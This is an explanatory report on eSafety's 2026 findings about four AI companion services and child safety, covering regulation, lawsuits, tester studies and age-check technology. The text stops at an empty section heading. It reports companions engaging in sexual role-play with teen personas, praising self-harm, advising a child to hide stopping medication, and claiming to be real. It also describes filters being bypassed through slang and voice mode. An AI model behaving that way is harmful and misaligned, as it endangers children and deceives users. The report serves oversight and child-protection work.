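# Australia's 2026 eSafety report on AI companion chatbots and child safety

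## AI companions, the four services and the regulator's powers

On 24 March 2026 the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), Australia's online safety regulator, reported that none of four AI companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, had robust age checks between July and September 2025. It also found that Nomi, Chai and Chub AI did not direct users to help when self-harm came up in their messages, and that each of the three had at least some AI models whose output it did not check for sexual material about children, self-harm content or pornography. These findings rest on answers that eSafety compelled the companies to give. It summarised the answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* but did not test whether they were true.

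### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is a chatbot marketed as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance, while an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is marketed mainly for tasks, information and learning. The regulator, eSafety, makes a similar distinction in its August 2026 press release *From homework to heartache*. The distinction is based more on purpose than technology, since both can run on the same kind of model, and Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said in eSafety's release on the March report that the two were starting to blur. But her office questioned only companion makers, so the findings do not extend to assistants, which far more children use.

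Companion services turn a general language model into a particular character mostly through text. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of writing to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Before the user's first message, the company inserts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on the model's role, tone and limits that the user normally never sees. The prompt usually comes with a character description, which gives a name, a history, a temperament and perhaps some sample dialogue. The model then receives the conversation so far, ending with the newest message, and produces a reply that fits all of this text. The same model plays a different character when it is given a different description.

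Users often write the description themselves. Nomi's users, for instance, supply a companion's backstory, inclinations, appearance, preferences and boundaries. The company can also add to this description. Nomi told eSafety that, after the period the report covers, it added a hidden instruction to every companion's "Boundaries" section to reject sexual material about children and encouragement of self-harm. Such instructions influence a model's responses but don't guarantee them, so they can't replace separate checks on the prompt (what the user sends) and the output (what the model produces). A company can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all reported fine-tuning their models on users' past conversations.

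### The four services

Character.AI, owned by Character Technologies, Inc., is the largest of the four. eSafety cited nearly 160,000 monthly active users in Australia in June 2025. Adults could chat with characters they designed or chose, within limits. The company reported filtering "not safe for work" content, a loose term that usually means sexual or very violent material. Users under 18 had a separate version with stricter filters, fewer characters and some parental controls.

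Glimpse.AI, Inc., which runs Nomi, reported a total staff of seven. Nomi users could not share the companions they created with anyone else, or upload their own pictures for a companion to resemble.

Chai, from Chai Research Corp., has a public feed where users discover characters, and the company describes activity on the app as fiction storytelling. Users could switch "not safe for work" content on or off. Chub AI Inc. offered the same switch on Chub AI, which has since withdrawn from Australia. Chub AI reported having no proprietary model. It built its service entirely on models that open-source communities had fine-tuned and shared, and it fine-tuned some of them further.

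Each company's terms of service set a minimum age, but eSafety did not publish those ages. Only Character.AI described a version meant for under-18s.

eSafety called all four companies relatively small, and the other three smaller than Character.AI. Their reach among Australian children differs just as sharply. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 5% had ever used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. The last two figures correspond to roughly eight and six children in the sample, too few to say which service is the more popular.

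### eSafety and the Online Safety Act 2021

eSafety takes its powers from the Australian Government's *Online Safety Act 2021*. Much of the Act concerns individual items of content. eSafety can, for example, order a service to remove an intimate image that someone posted without consent. Part 4 is concerned instead with how services run, and it is the source of the Basic Online Safety Expectations (the Expectations), the Government's statement of the reasonable steps online services should take to keep users safe.

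The Minister for Communications first set the Expectations in January 2022 and amended them in May 2024. They apply to social media, to messaging and similar services, and to a broad class of websites and apps that includes some services built on generative AI. Under the Expectations, companies should take reasonable steps to make their services safe to use. Where children are likely to use a service, their best interests should be a primary consideration in its design. Companies should also keep children away from "class 2" material, which is broadly pornography and other content rated for adults only.

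A further section deals with generative AI. *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies* (Gordon and Levitan, 2025), a note for the law firm MinterEllison, lists the section's example steps, which include assessing risks throughout design and deployment, keeping unlawful and harmful material out of training data as far as practicable, and detecting prompts that would generate such material. Most of what eSafety later asked the four companies follows from that list.

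Neither the Act nor the Expectations defines "reasonable". eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) bases the test on what a properly informed, reasonable person would do in the circumstances, and each company has to justify its own choices. eSafety considers both the company's resources and the severity of the harm. For a firm of seven people whose product might generate sexual material about children, the small staff is a reason to expect less, while the severity of the harm is a reason to expect more.

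### From notice to published summary

A transparency notice legally requires a service to report how it is meeting the Expectations. eSafety can require regular reports under section 49 of the Act or, as it did here, a single report under section 56.

1. eSafety chooses the company. It must consider complaints from the previous 12 months, weaknesses in the company's safety practices and terms of use, and any earlier breach of the reporting rules. It may add other matters, such as whether children use the service. eSafety said that its choice of these four did not in itself signal more concern about them than about other services.
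2. It sends a written notice with a response template. The notice specifies the Expectations at issue, the period the report must cover and a deadline at least 28 days away. A company that objects can seek an internal review or go to the Administrative Review Tribunal.
3. The company fills in the template, which may call for yes-or-no answers, descriptions or figures. It must answer truthfully and as fully as it is able. Commercial confidentiality is no ground for leaving something out, though the company can mark what it thinks eSafety should not publish and give reasons.
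4. eSafety weighs those requests and writes a summary. In this case it withheld some details, including information that could affect public safety, and consulted companies again before publication.
5. It publishes the summary with the companies' names. The Government's stated aim when it proposed the system was to "encourage uplift through imposing reputational costs for non-compliance".

For the four companion services the dates were:

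- **16 October 2025:** eSafety gave the notices. (Gordon and Levitan date them to 23 October.)
- **1 July to 30 September 2025:** the reporting period, meaning the months the answers describe.
- **24 March 2026:** eSafety published the report, and the news agency behind Bernama's *AI Companion Services Are Exposing Children To Harmful Content, Australian Regulator Warns* (2026) carried the story that day.

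The reporting period lasted three months, which appears to be shorter than the Act allows. Section 56(3) sets a minimum of six months for the period that a one-off report covers. eSafety's report does not explain the difference, though the shorter period does not change what the companies said about those months.

### Which rules carry a fine

Three sets of rules bear on the findings, and only two of them carry a financial penalty.

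| | What a company must or should do | What eSafety can do if it falls short | Maximum penalty, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Expectations | Take reasonable steps to keep users safe | Publish a statement of non-compliance | None |
| Duty to answer a notice | Report truthfully, in the required form and on time | Warn the company, name it publicly or go to court | A$825,000 a day |
| Codes and standards | Meet specific requirements on illegal and age-restricted material | Warn the company, direct it to comply (codes) or go to court | A$49.5 million |

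Under section 45(4) of the Act, the Minister's determination "does not impose a duty that is enforceable by proceedings in a court", and the sections that establish the Expectations contain no civil penalty. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2022) repeats the point. *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), a note by the law firm Mallesons on the draft of a law that has since passed, also calls the Expectations non-binding. The sanction is publicity, through a statement of non-compliance that eSafety can issue over a single unmet Expectation. eSafety can certify compliance only if a company met every relevant Expectation throughout a given period.

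A company could tell eSafety that it made no attempt to check ages without being fined under the Expectations, but it could be fined for refusing to answer. Section 57 sets a maximum of 500 penalty units for failing to comply with a notice, and a court can multiply that by five for a company. When the notices went out, a unit was worth A$330, so the maximum for a company was A$825,000, which eSafety described as a daily maximum. The unit rose to A$364 for conduct from 1 July 2026, according to the federal Commercial Building Disclosure programme, whose fines use the same unit. The equivalent maximum is now A$910,000.

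The codes and standards made under Part 9 of the Act are binding. Industry associations draft the codes and eSafety registers them, while eSafety writes the standards itself. eSafety can direct a company to comply with a code, and the company can face penalties if it ignores the direction. A company that breaches a standard can be taken to court without first receiving a direction. The maximum penalty is 150,000 penalty units, which was A$49.5 million at the 2025 rate and is A$54.6 million at the new rate, the figure eSafety quoted in August 2026.

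The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards, which deal with the worst content, already required companion services to report sexual material about children. The Age-Restricted Material Codes for services of this kind, which deal with pornography, self-harm and similar content, took effect only on 9 March 2026. A service with no age check in September 2025 therefore fell short of the Expectations, but the same gap a year later could breach an enforceable code. eSafety may also use a company's answers to a notice when it assesses compliance with the codes and standards.

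The two maximum penalties are easy to confuse. eSafety gave both in its short announcement of the notices, and Gordon and Levitan then mistook the A$49.5 million for the maximum penalty for failing to answer.

### CSEA material and age assurance

Child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material includes material that sexualises and exploits a child, whether or not it shows an assault. Under Australian law, this includes text and AI-generated material. A companion that writes a sexual scene about a child has therefore produced CSEA material, even though the scene contains no picture and no real child.

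Known CSEA material is material that someone has already confirmed as such and recorded in a database as a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. A service can detect it by hashing uploaded files and checking for a match. New CSEA material isn't in any database, so a service needs another tool to find it, such as a list of banned words or a classifier, which is a model that sorts text or images into categories. Content generated by a companion's model is almost by definition new. Hash matching can stop a user from uploading a known image, but it cannot screen a conversation.

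Age assurance means any method of verifying a user's age (for example, from an identity document), estimating it (for example, from a photograph of their face) or inferring it (for example, from how they use their account). Asking users to enter a date of birth is self-declaration, which eSafety does not regard as adequate by itself. During the reporting period, the four services relied on self-declaration, on the age ratings in the Apple and Google app stores, or on both.

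## What was known about companions and children before October 2025

By October 2025, adults posing as teenagers had obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice from companions on Character.AI, and several American families had sued its owner over harm to their children. There was much less evidence on the other three services. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, had tested Nomi, but its main findings do not mention Chai or Chub AI. The other large test that year covered only Character.AI.

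### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life on 28 February 2024, according to *AI chatbot platform raises alarm over child safety*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn her son into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* lists the other defendants as Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google had rehired both men in August 2024 and paid to license Character.AI's technology.

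More families later complained about Character.AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of the service recounts two of their complaints. One family said their 17-year-old son had cut himself off from others, lost weight and become violent towards his parents after a companion suggested killing them for limiting his screen time. Another said their daughter, then 11, had encountered sexualised conversations on the service since she was about nine.

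In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, so the decision did not establish what the chatbot had done or whether it contributed to Setzer's death.

The case ended before a trial could decide either point. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the agreements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas and still needed court approval. Duffy counted four cases besides Garcia's. The Florida court then dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case,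 according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 suit and identified potential breaches of consumer protection and privacy law. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, no other state attorney general had sued, though Pennsylvania's medical board had brought an action in May over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor.

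According to Kentucky's complaint, which cites the company's own records, users had created more than 21.6 million US accounts on the service by 13 March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. That is about one account in ten, not counting any children who entered an adult's date of birth.

### eSafety's advisory of February 2025

eSafety published its own warning on 18 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* entry on the advisory. In eSafety's *AI chatbots and companions*, written mainly for parents and teachers, the regulator counted more than 100 available companions and said that many lacked any means of enforcing age limits. It warned of dangerous advice on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and of dependency and withdrawal from other people. It also thought that repeated sexualised conversation could make a child easier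 for an adult to groom, and that emotional attachment could lead to overspending on paid features.

The advisory contained little evidence of how common this was in Australia. eSafety cited "recent reports" that some children were using chatbots for hours a day but gave no figures, and the only death it mentioned was that of a 14-year-old boy in the United States. In its media release, *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*, eSafety left out "some" and said that children were using chatbots for hours daily. eSafety said in the advisory that it would use its powers under the Expectations and the industry codes, and it sent the notices eight months later.

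### Common Sense Media's tests

On 30 April 2025 Common Sense Media rated companions an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) lists the services tested as Character.AI, Nomi, Replika "and others", and The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* (2025) adds Snapchat. Specialists from a Stanford University mental health laboratory advised on Common Sense Media's assessment.

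The testers set up accounts modelled on users of different ages, including 14, 17 and 21, and tried to prompt harmful replies. They worked from a list of harms that drew on earlier research into human-chatbot relationships and included sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, misinformation, verbal abuse, hate, substance abuse and self-harm.

Character.AI, the only service in the group that admitted teenagers, had extra filters on teenage accounts. It refused many sexual prompts and generally answered obvious references to self-harm with a suicide hotline number or another suitable reply. Testers got past the filters with subtler wording and, in some cases, by switching from typing to voice. In voice mode, a companion engaged in sexual role-play with a tester who had said they were 14. The text filter also blocked a request for instructions for making napalm, but the same companion then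 gave them in voice mode.

Other failures involved poor judgement more than banned content. One companion supported a 14-year-old persona's decision to drop out of school. Another was enthusiastic about a tester's proposal to go camping away from other people, although the tester had described hearing voices and not eating. Companions often said they were not human, but every test account also had several exchanges in which a companion claimed to be real or to have feelings.

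Common Sense Media's overall assessment, *Social AI Companions*, reported that some companions hesitated but, with very little prodding, took part in sexual role-play describing underage boys. It did not name the services. Such text can be CSEA material in Australia, whatever the user's age.

The Character.AI assessment gives no number of accounts, prompts or hours, so its results can't show how often a teenager would encounter these failures in ordinary use. They do show that the failures could happen and that the testers found them easy to reproduce. Some of the prompts were also designed to break the safeguards. For instance, nearly every companion became abusive after a tester asked for brutal honesty with swearing. Common Sense Media had also taken a side in the policy debate, as it was then supporting bills in California and New York to protect minors from companions.

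The organisation reported that testers easily got around companion services' age gates, which matters for Nomi because eSafety would soon ask about age gates too. Separately, Futurism cited a report in *MIT Technology Review* from earlier in 2025 that a Nomi companion had encouraged an adult to end his life and suggested methods. Because the user was an adult, the case provides little evidence about Nomi's appeal to children, but a child who got past the age gate could have talked to the same kind of companion.

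### The test of Character.AI with child accounts

A second test provided figures, which Common Sense Media had not. ParentsTogether Action, a US parents' advocacy group, worked with Heat Initiative, a child-safety organisation, on *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025. Adult researchers created five child personas aged 12 to 15 and registered a Character.AI account for each. They registered the 12-year-old as 13, the youngest age the service allowed.

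The researchers picked ten companions to suit each persona's interests, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They talked with each of the 50 for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They went back to the 26 companions that had offered ideas and asked questions of their own, in conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. The exercise took about 50 hours.

The researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. They counted each reply with harmful content as one interaction, however long it was.

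| Category | Harmful replies | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Simulated sexual activity, flirting, excessive praise, advice to hide a relationship from parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be a real person, asking for more time together, mimicking human connection |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 | Threats with weapons, supportive comments about self-harm, promotion of drugs or alcohol |
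| Mental health risks | 58 | Unqualified advice, recommendations about medication, negative comments on self-worth |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Hateful language, failure to challenge a stereotype |

These categories group very different replies together. One companion advised a 13-year-old persona to stop taking her prescribed antidepressant and explained how to hide this from her parents. That counts as one instance, as does a reply with too much praise. ParentsTogether Action did not report the total number of replies it received, so the harmful share is unknown, and it ran no adult accounts for comparison. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves to see what would happen, and they spent most of their time with the liveliest companions.

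Even so, this is the stronger of the two tests as evidence about Character.AI. ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so readers can judge the replies. All five accounts were registered to minors, so the harmful replies came despite the stricter filters the company had introduced for teenagers in December 2024. In one conversation, the 13-year-old persona tried to describe self-harm, and the service blocked her message and offered a helpline. She then used a slang term for the same thing, and the companion replied that it sounded nice.

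Neither test could track a child's use over months, and ParentsTogether Action tested 24 of its 50 companions for only 15 minutes. Short conversations may make a chatbot look safer than it is. In a later *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), on chatbots and mental health, Common Sense Media found that models often responded well to clear prompts in brief exchanges, but their safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

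Outside testers also depend on the companies' tolerance. Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Common Sense Media on 16 September 2025, called on policymakers to act rather than rely on voluntary commitments by industry. In later written answers, Torney said that some AI companies' terms of use could be read as forbidding adults to pose as teenagers. A company might never enforce such a term against a child-safety group, but it could threaten legal action or close an account halfway through an assessment.

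### What teenagers reported, and the evidence of benefit

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. According to Robb's presentation of the results, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. eSafety's later survey of Australians aged 10 to 17 found that only 8% had ever used one. The surveys differed in country, age range and questions, so the American figures are a poor guide to how many Australian children use companions.

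About a third of American teenagers who used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. A similar share had discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person. But 80% of users spent more time with their real friends than with companions. Half of all the teenagers surveyed distrusted the information and advice that companions gave, though those aged 13 and 14 were more trusting.

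Common Sense Media also acknowledged some possible benefits. A companion could let a teenager discuss a subject they weren't ready to raise with anyone they knew, such as sexuality. It could also help with creative writing or give sensible advice on friendship and peer pressure. But the organisation objected that teenagers could not get these benefits without the risks, because the same companion would talk about nearly anything. It suggested that an ordinary AI assistant might be less risky to talk to.

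The research on loneliness is harder to interpret. Common Sense Media examined two studies that companion developers often cite, neither of which was about children. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* followed users for one week and found the largest drop in loneliness on the first day. Common Sense Media interpreted the results as showing a similar pattern in a control group that did not use a companion, which would mean the companion accounted for little of the improvement. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* reported better results among students who had used Replika for more than a month. But its data came from late 2021, when Replika was not programmed to start intimate relationships. Common Sense Media's testers found that the 2025 version started or invited them almost immediately.

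Common Sense Media contrasted these studies with a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which found that people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. The association could run in either direction, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Together, the three studies do not settle whether chatbots benefit children.

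### What eSafety asked in October 2025

Tests had shown the messages a companion might send a teenager, but not how many people a company employed on safety, which of its models had filters or what material it had trained them on. Common Sense Media had looked for transparency reports from companion services and found none. A legal notice could compel companies to supply this kind of information.

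In September 2025, a month before Australia issued its notices, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. The commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information. Only one of them, Character Technologies, also received an Australian notice.

eSafety asked about three kinds of material: CSEA material, self-harm material and pornography, in which it included sexually explicit chats with children. For each company it wanted to know:

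- how the service checked ages and enforced its terms of use
- how many staff worked on safety, and how many confirmed reports of harmful material the company had received
- which models the service ran on, and how the company screened their training data
- whether the company did red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for safety failures so that they can be fixed
- how the service checked prompts and outputs, and the error rate of each tool it used

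The notices covered emotional dependence much less than eSafety's advisory or the American tests did. It came up mainly in questions about design, such as whether a service reminded users that they were talking to an AI, told them how long they had been chatting or suggested other sources of help.

Commissioner Inman Grant said the risk to children was the main reason for acting. In eSafety's announcement, she said many of these chatbots could hold sexually explicit conversations with minors, and that there were concerns they might also encourage suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. eSafety acted soon after registering new codes on age-restricted material, which would extend to chatbots that had previously had few obligations.

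eSafety said it chose these four because they were popular. In its October announcement, it called all of them popular but gave a user figure only for Character.AI. In March 2026 it described them as among the most popular companions with Australian children, citing a survey it had carried out after sending the notices. The survey supports including Character.AI, but the case for Nomi and Chub AI is weaker because so few of the children surveyed had used either.

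eSafety said that its choice of these four did not signal greater concern about them, and that other services available in Australia might be doing better or worse. The American evidence is consistent with that caution. Replika had received the same "unacceptable" rating as Character.AI and Nomi, and in August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) had recommended that no one under 18 use Meta AI, which was open to children from the age of 13. eSafety questioned neither Replika's maker nor Meta in October.

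## How children could get into the services, July to September 2025

Between July and September 2025, a child could get into an adult companion service by giving a false age, downloading an app despite its age rating, or both. eSafety found no stronger age restrictions at any of the four companies. According to Commissioner Inman Grant, quoted in Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*, none of them had "any meaningful age checks" and they relied mainly on what users said about themselves at sign-up.

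### Why eSafety judged the age gates inadequate

A service that relies only on self-declaration does not check the user's answer, so a child can get in by claiming to be old enough. eSafety had objected to this before it sent the notices. It collected information about age assurance from seven companies in late 2024, according to its *Key Issues Brief* (2026), which staff prepared for a parliamentary hearing. In the report that followed in February 2025, it called sole reliance on self-declaration "both flawed and inadequate".

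An app-store age rating keeps a child out only if the store enforces it. During the reporting period, Apple's age assurance applied only when parental controls were on, so a child using a phone with those controls off could download an adult-rated companion app. eSafety gave no equivalent detail for Google Play. Ratings also have no effect on a service that people open in a browser, as they could with Chub AI's website. eSafety did not say which of the four companies relied on ratings, which on self-declaration and which on both.

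The companies differed more in what they did when they found a user below their minimum age. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi reported permanently banning or suspending the account, while Chai took no action.

Banning underage users only helps if the company finds them, and eSafety did not publish how many underage accounts any company had closed. Without a reliable age check at sign-up, a banned child might also have been able to open a new account with a different date of birth. Character.AI admitted users from the age of 13, so the ban did not apply to most teenagers. A 15-year-old who posed as an adult was allowed on the service, but not on the adult version they were using.

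### What a child could reach inside

The "not safe for work" switches on Chai and Chub AI helped adults avoid explicit material if they wanted to, but did little to stop a child who wanted to find it.

Chai had one measure aimed at children. It removed characters from its public feed and default search when its classifiers flagged them as inappropriate for children. eSafety's summary does not mention deletion, so users may still have been able to reach these characters by another route and chat with them.

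Nomi let users write their own companions' descriptions. It reported blocking certain keywords and descriptions to prevent users from creating companions that appeared to be minors, but this did not stop children from creating adult companions.

None of these three companies reported robust safeguards within the service or clear reminders that the user was talking to an AI, though Nomi said it put watermarks on material in its free version. eSafety's position is that if children are likely to use a service, the company should take reasonable steps to keep harmful material from them, even if its terms of service allow only adults. eSafety's survey suggests that 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app meant for adults.

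### Character.AI's under-18 version

Character.AI reported several differences between its under-18 version and the adult one:

- The model had additional guardrails and extensive "alignment", which here means training to keep its replies within the company's rules.
- The classifiers filtered out a larger share of content on harmful topics.
- Users could choose from a narrower set of characters.
- Parents had some controls and could see some information about their child's use.
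- A notice appeared after the user had spent an hour on the service.

The company also said it had worked on this version with ConnectSafely and the Digital Wellness Lab, two American organisations concerned with children and technology.

Character.AI's protections for under-18s depended on the date of birth the child entered. A 14-year-old who entered their real one got the stricter model, the shorter list of characters and the hourly notice. If the same child claimed to be 20, Character.AI provided the adult version, whose filters against explicit content were less conservative. The child's parents would have had no under-18 account to supervise.

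The stricter version may even have encouraged some teenagers to lie about their age. A classifier set to catch more harmful messages usually blocks more harmless ones too, and a teenager tired of interrupted stories can avoid this by claiming to be an adult. Children who gave their real age weren't fully protected either, as ParentsTogether Action had recorded hundreds of harmful replies on accounts registered to minors. eSafety reported that Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat from its under-18 version.

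### Chub AI's block and the VPN message

Chub AI told eSafety that from July 2025 it had "completely blocked" adult-oriented and otherwise explicit companions for all users in Australia. If so, Australian children should have found far fewer such companions on Chub AI in those months than its explicit-content switch would suggest.

But when Australians searched Chub AI for some companions, they saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's connection through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so the user appears to be there. Chub AI was restricting explicit companions in Australia while telling Australians, including any children, how to get around the restriction. The company's claim could still be true, because a person using a VPN no longer appears to be in Australia. eSafety published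 the claim and the message together and did not test the block.

Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, the day after the reporting period ended, during discussions with eSafety about the Expectations. eSafety said it still sent the company a notice because it could not be certain that the service would stay out of Australia. Services that block a country usually identify users' locations from their internet addresses, so people in Australia may also be able to reach Chub AI with a VPN.

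### How accurate the alternatives were

The companies could have bought better age checks. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, ran a trial of age-checking technologies for the Australian Government and completed its report in August 2025. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. It did not examine how any companion service would use them.

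**Documents and records.** Some age-check tools find a person's date of birth in a passport, driver's licence, bank record or similar source, then check that the record belongs to the person asking for access, for example by matching a selfie to the document's photograph. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C Age Verification* (2025) describes a test in which 328 people tried to get into age-restricted services, some using their real credentials and others trying to bypass the check. The tools let in 2.95% of people who were too young and turned away 3.07% of those who were old enough.

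The scheme says elsewhere in the document that these figures are for the best-performing systems, so a typical tool may do worse. One supplier, Verifymy, wrongly blocked up to half of 18- and 19-year-olds and 17% of adults aged 25 or over at an age check set at 18.

**Facial estimation** uses a model trained on faces of known age to estimate a user's age from a selfie. The supplier should then delete the image. In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), the best systems were wrong by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Across the tools tested, the average error was 2.15 years for people aged 16 and 17. An error of that size can easily let a 17-year-old pass an 18+ age check.

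**Age inference** tools work out a person's likely age from other facts about them. For example, someone on the Australian electoral roll is probably at least 18, and someone in Year 9 is probably 13 to 15. A tool can also use weaker clues, such as slang common among younger children. The trial did not measure how often these inferences are wrong. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* (2025) is a desk review of documents and interviews, and its listed criterion is accuracy "as claimed" by the supplier.

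| Method | Too young but let through | Old enough but turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and records, several age gates | 2.95% | 3.07% |
| Facial estimation, gate at 13 | 45% of 10-year-olds, 63% of 12-year-olds | 24% of 13-year-olds, 6% of 15-year-olds |
| Facial estimation, gate at 16 | 25% of under-13s, 73% of 15-year-olds | 14% of 16-year-olds, 9% of 17-year-olds |
| Inference | Not measured | Not measured |

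The table makes the gap between the first two methods look larger than it is. The figures for documents combine people of many ages, while those for faces mostly cover people close to the age limit, where estimation is least accurate. But facial estimation also made many errors with people further from the limit, including letting through 38% of 13-year-olds when the limit was 16. That figure excludes two suppliers whose tools performed so poorly that those running the scheme thought they would skew the average.

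Adult companion services need to check that users are at least 18, but the scheme's detailed error tables do not cover checks at that age. Its summary figures suggest that few children would get through if a service admitted only people who looked at least 21 or 22. However, according to the same summary, the tools reliably reject 11- and 12-year-olds when the minimum age is 13, while the detailed results show that they let through 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds. This is a reason for some caution about the summary's figure for 18.

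The scheme recommends a buffer for this reason. In its example, a service for adults admits anyone who appears to be 21 or over, refuses anyone who appears to be under 15 and asks everyone in between for a second check, such as an identity document. Most older adults would then need only the facial estimate, but many adults aged 18 to 20 would also need the second check.

How a company uses an age-check tool can matter as much as the tool itself. Australia began restricting social media accounts for under-16s in December 2025, and eSafety found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check despite signs that the result might be false. If a tool wrongly passes a quarter of under-13s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, about 58% will get through within three tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because the face stays the same, but a child can change the lighting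 or the angle. Early research cited by eSafety found that the share of under-16s with accounts fell from 49.7% before the restrictions to 31.3% after.

### The privacy objection

People tell companion chatbots about sex, illness and distress. A document check can tie a person's legal name to their account, so a leak could expose those conversations along with the name.

The digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia also rejected the description of age assurance as "private, efficient and effective" in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*. It called this an aspiration that did not hold across all the methods tested, and pointed to significant gaps and margins of error. Its chair, John Pane, had been the only digital-rights representative on the trial's 20-person advisory board, according to Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial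 with hyperbole*. He resigned in August 2025 over the preliminary findings. The Australian Government concluded from the trial that age assurance was "practical and achievable", though it accepted that no single method suited every use.

The main reply to the privacy objection is that a companion service does not need to see anyone's documents. A separate supplier can do the check and tell the service only whether the user is an adult, without needing to know what the user says to a companion. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that 18 of 24 document and record suppliers had tools that gave only a yes-or-no answer. Most suppliers of facial estimation said they deleted images straight after the estimate, and two could process them on the user's own device.

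This is a good answer when suppliers follow it, but a minority kept full document or biometric data on every user, although no one had asked for it, in case investigators later wanted it. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* reports that some were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. The trial compared suppliers' stated practices with their privacy policies and tested how the tools worked, but for document and record checks it ran no penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. So its privacy evidence is stronger on how suppliers designed their tools than on whether an attacker could reach the data.

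Age inference raises a different privacy problem. The Age Check Certification Scheme was more comfortable with a single check, after which the supplier discards the data, than with continuous monitoring, which can turn into profiling. A companion service that estimated age from conversations would be closer to continuous monitoring. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi already used past conversations to fine-tune their models, so they had the data to estimate age this way, but doing so would put users' most private messages to another use.

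### Who the checks could exclude

Some adults have no identity document to prove their age. In remote parts of Australia, many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people lack a birth certificate or driver's licence, and poor internet access makes online checks even harder. One study cited by the Age Check Certification Scheme gave the Gäṉgaṉ homeland a digital inclusion score of 39.0, compared with a national average of 73.2. Children are also less likely to have identity documents. This doesn't prevent a service from restricting access to adults, but it makes it hard to tell 13-year-olds from 12-year-olds, as Character.AI's minimum age required.

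Facial age estimation requires no documents, but it was less accurate for people with darker skin. The average error was 3.01 years for the two darkest of six skin types and 2.55 years for the two lightest. The Age Check Certification Scheme considered this acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment law that tolerates differences of up to a fifth. It applied the rule to the average error, though, and suggested further work on how often people of each skin tone are wrongly admitted or refused. It found no consistent evidence that the tools performed worse for First Nations users, but it had tested too few of them to be confident.

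The usual reply is to offer more than one method. The main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial found that using several in sequence could help people without formal identification and reduce bias. Someone wrongly refused by a facial age estimate could show a document, and someone without a document could use another record. DigiChek, one of the suppliers, used school enrolment records for children and had registrars confirm adults' identities in person. These alternatives take work to set up, and each has to be strict enough that children can't use it as an easier way in.

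## How the services checked for sexual, abuse and self-harm material, July to September 2025

Once a child was past the age gate, protection depended on how the service checked its models and conversations. Character.AI reported checking every model that eSafety expected it to check. Chai and Nomi left some models unchecked, and Chub AI did not check what any of its models produced. eSafety published the percentage of each company's models that had checking tools in place, but these percentages do not measure how much harmful material the tools caught.

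### The four points at which a service can act

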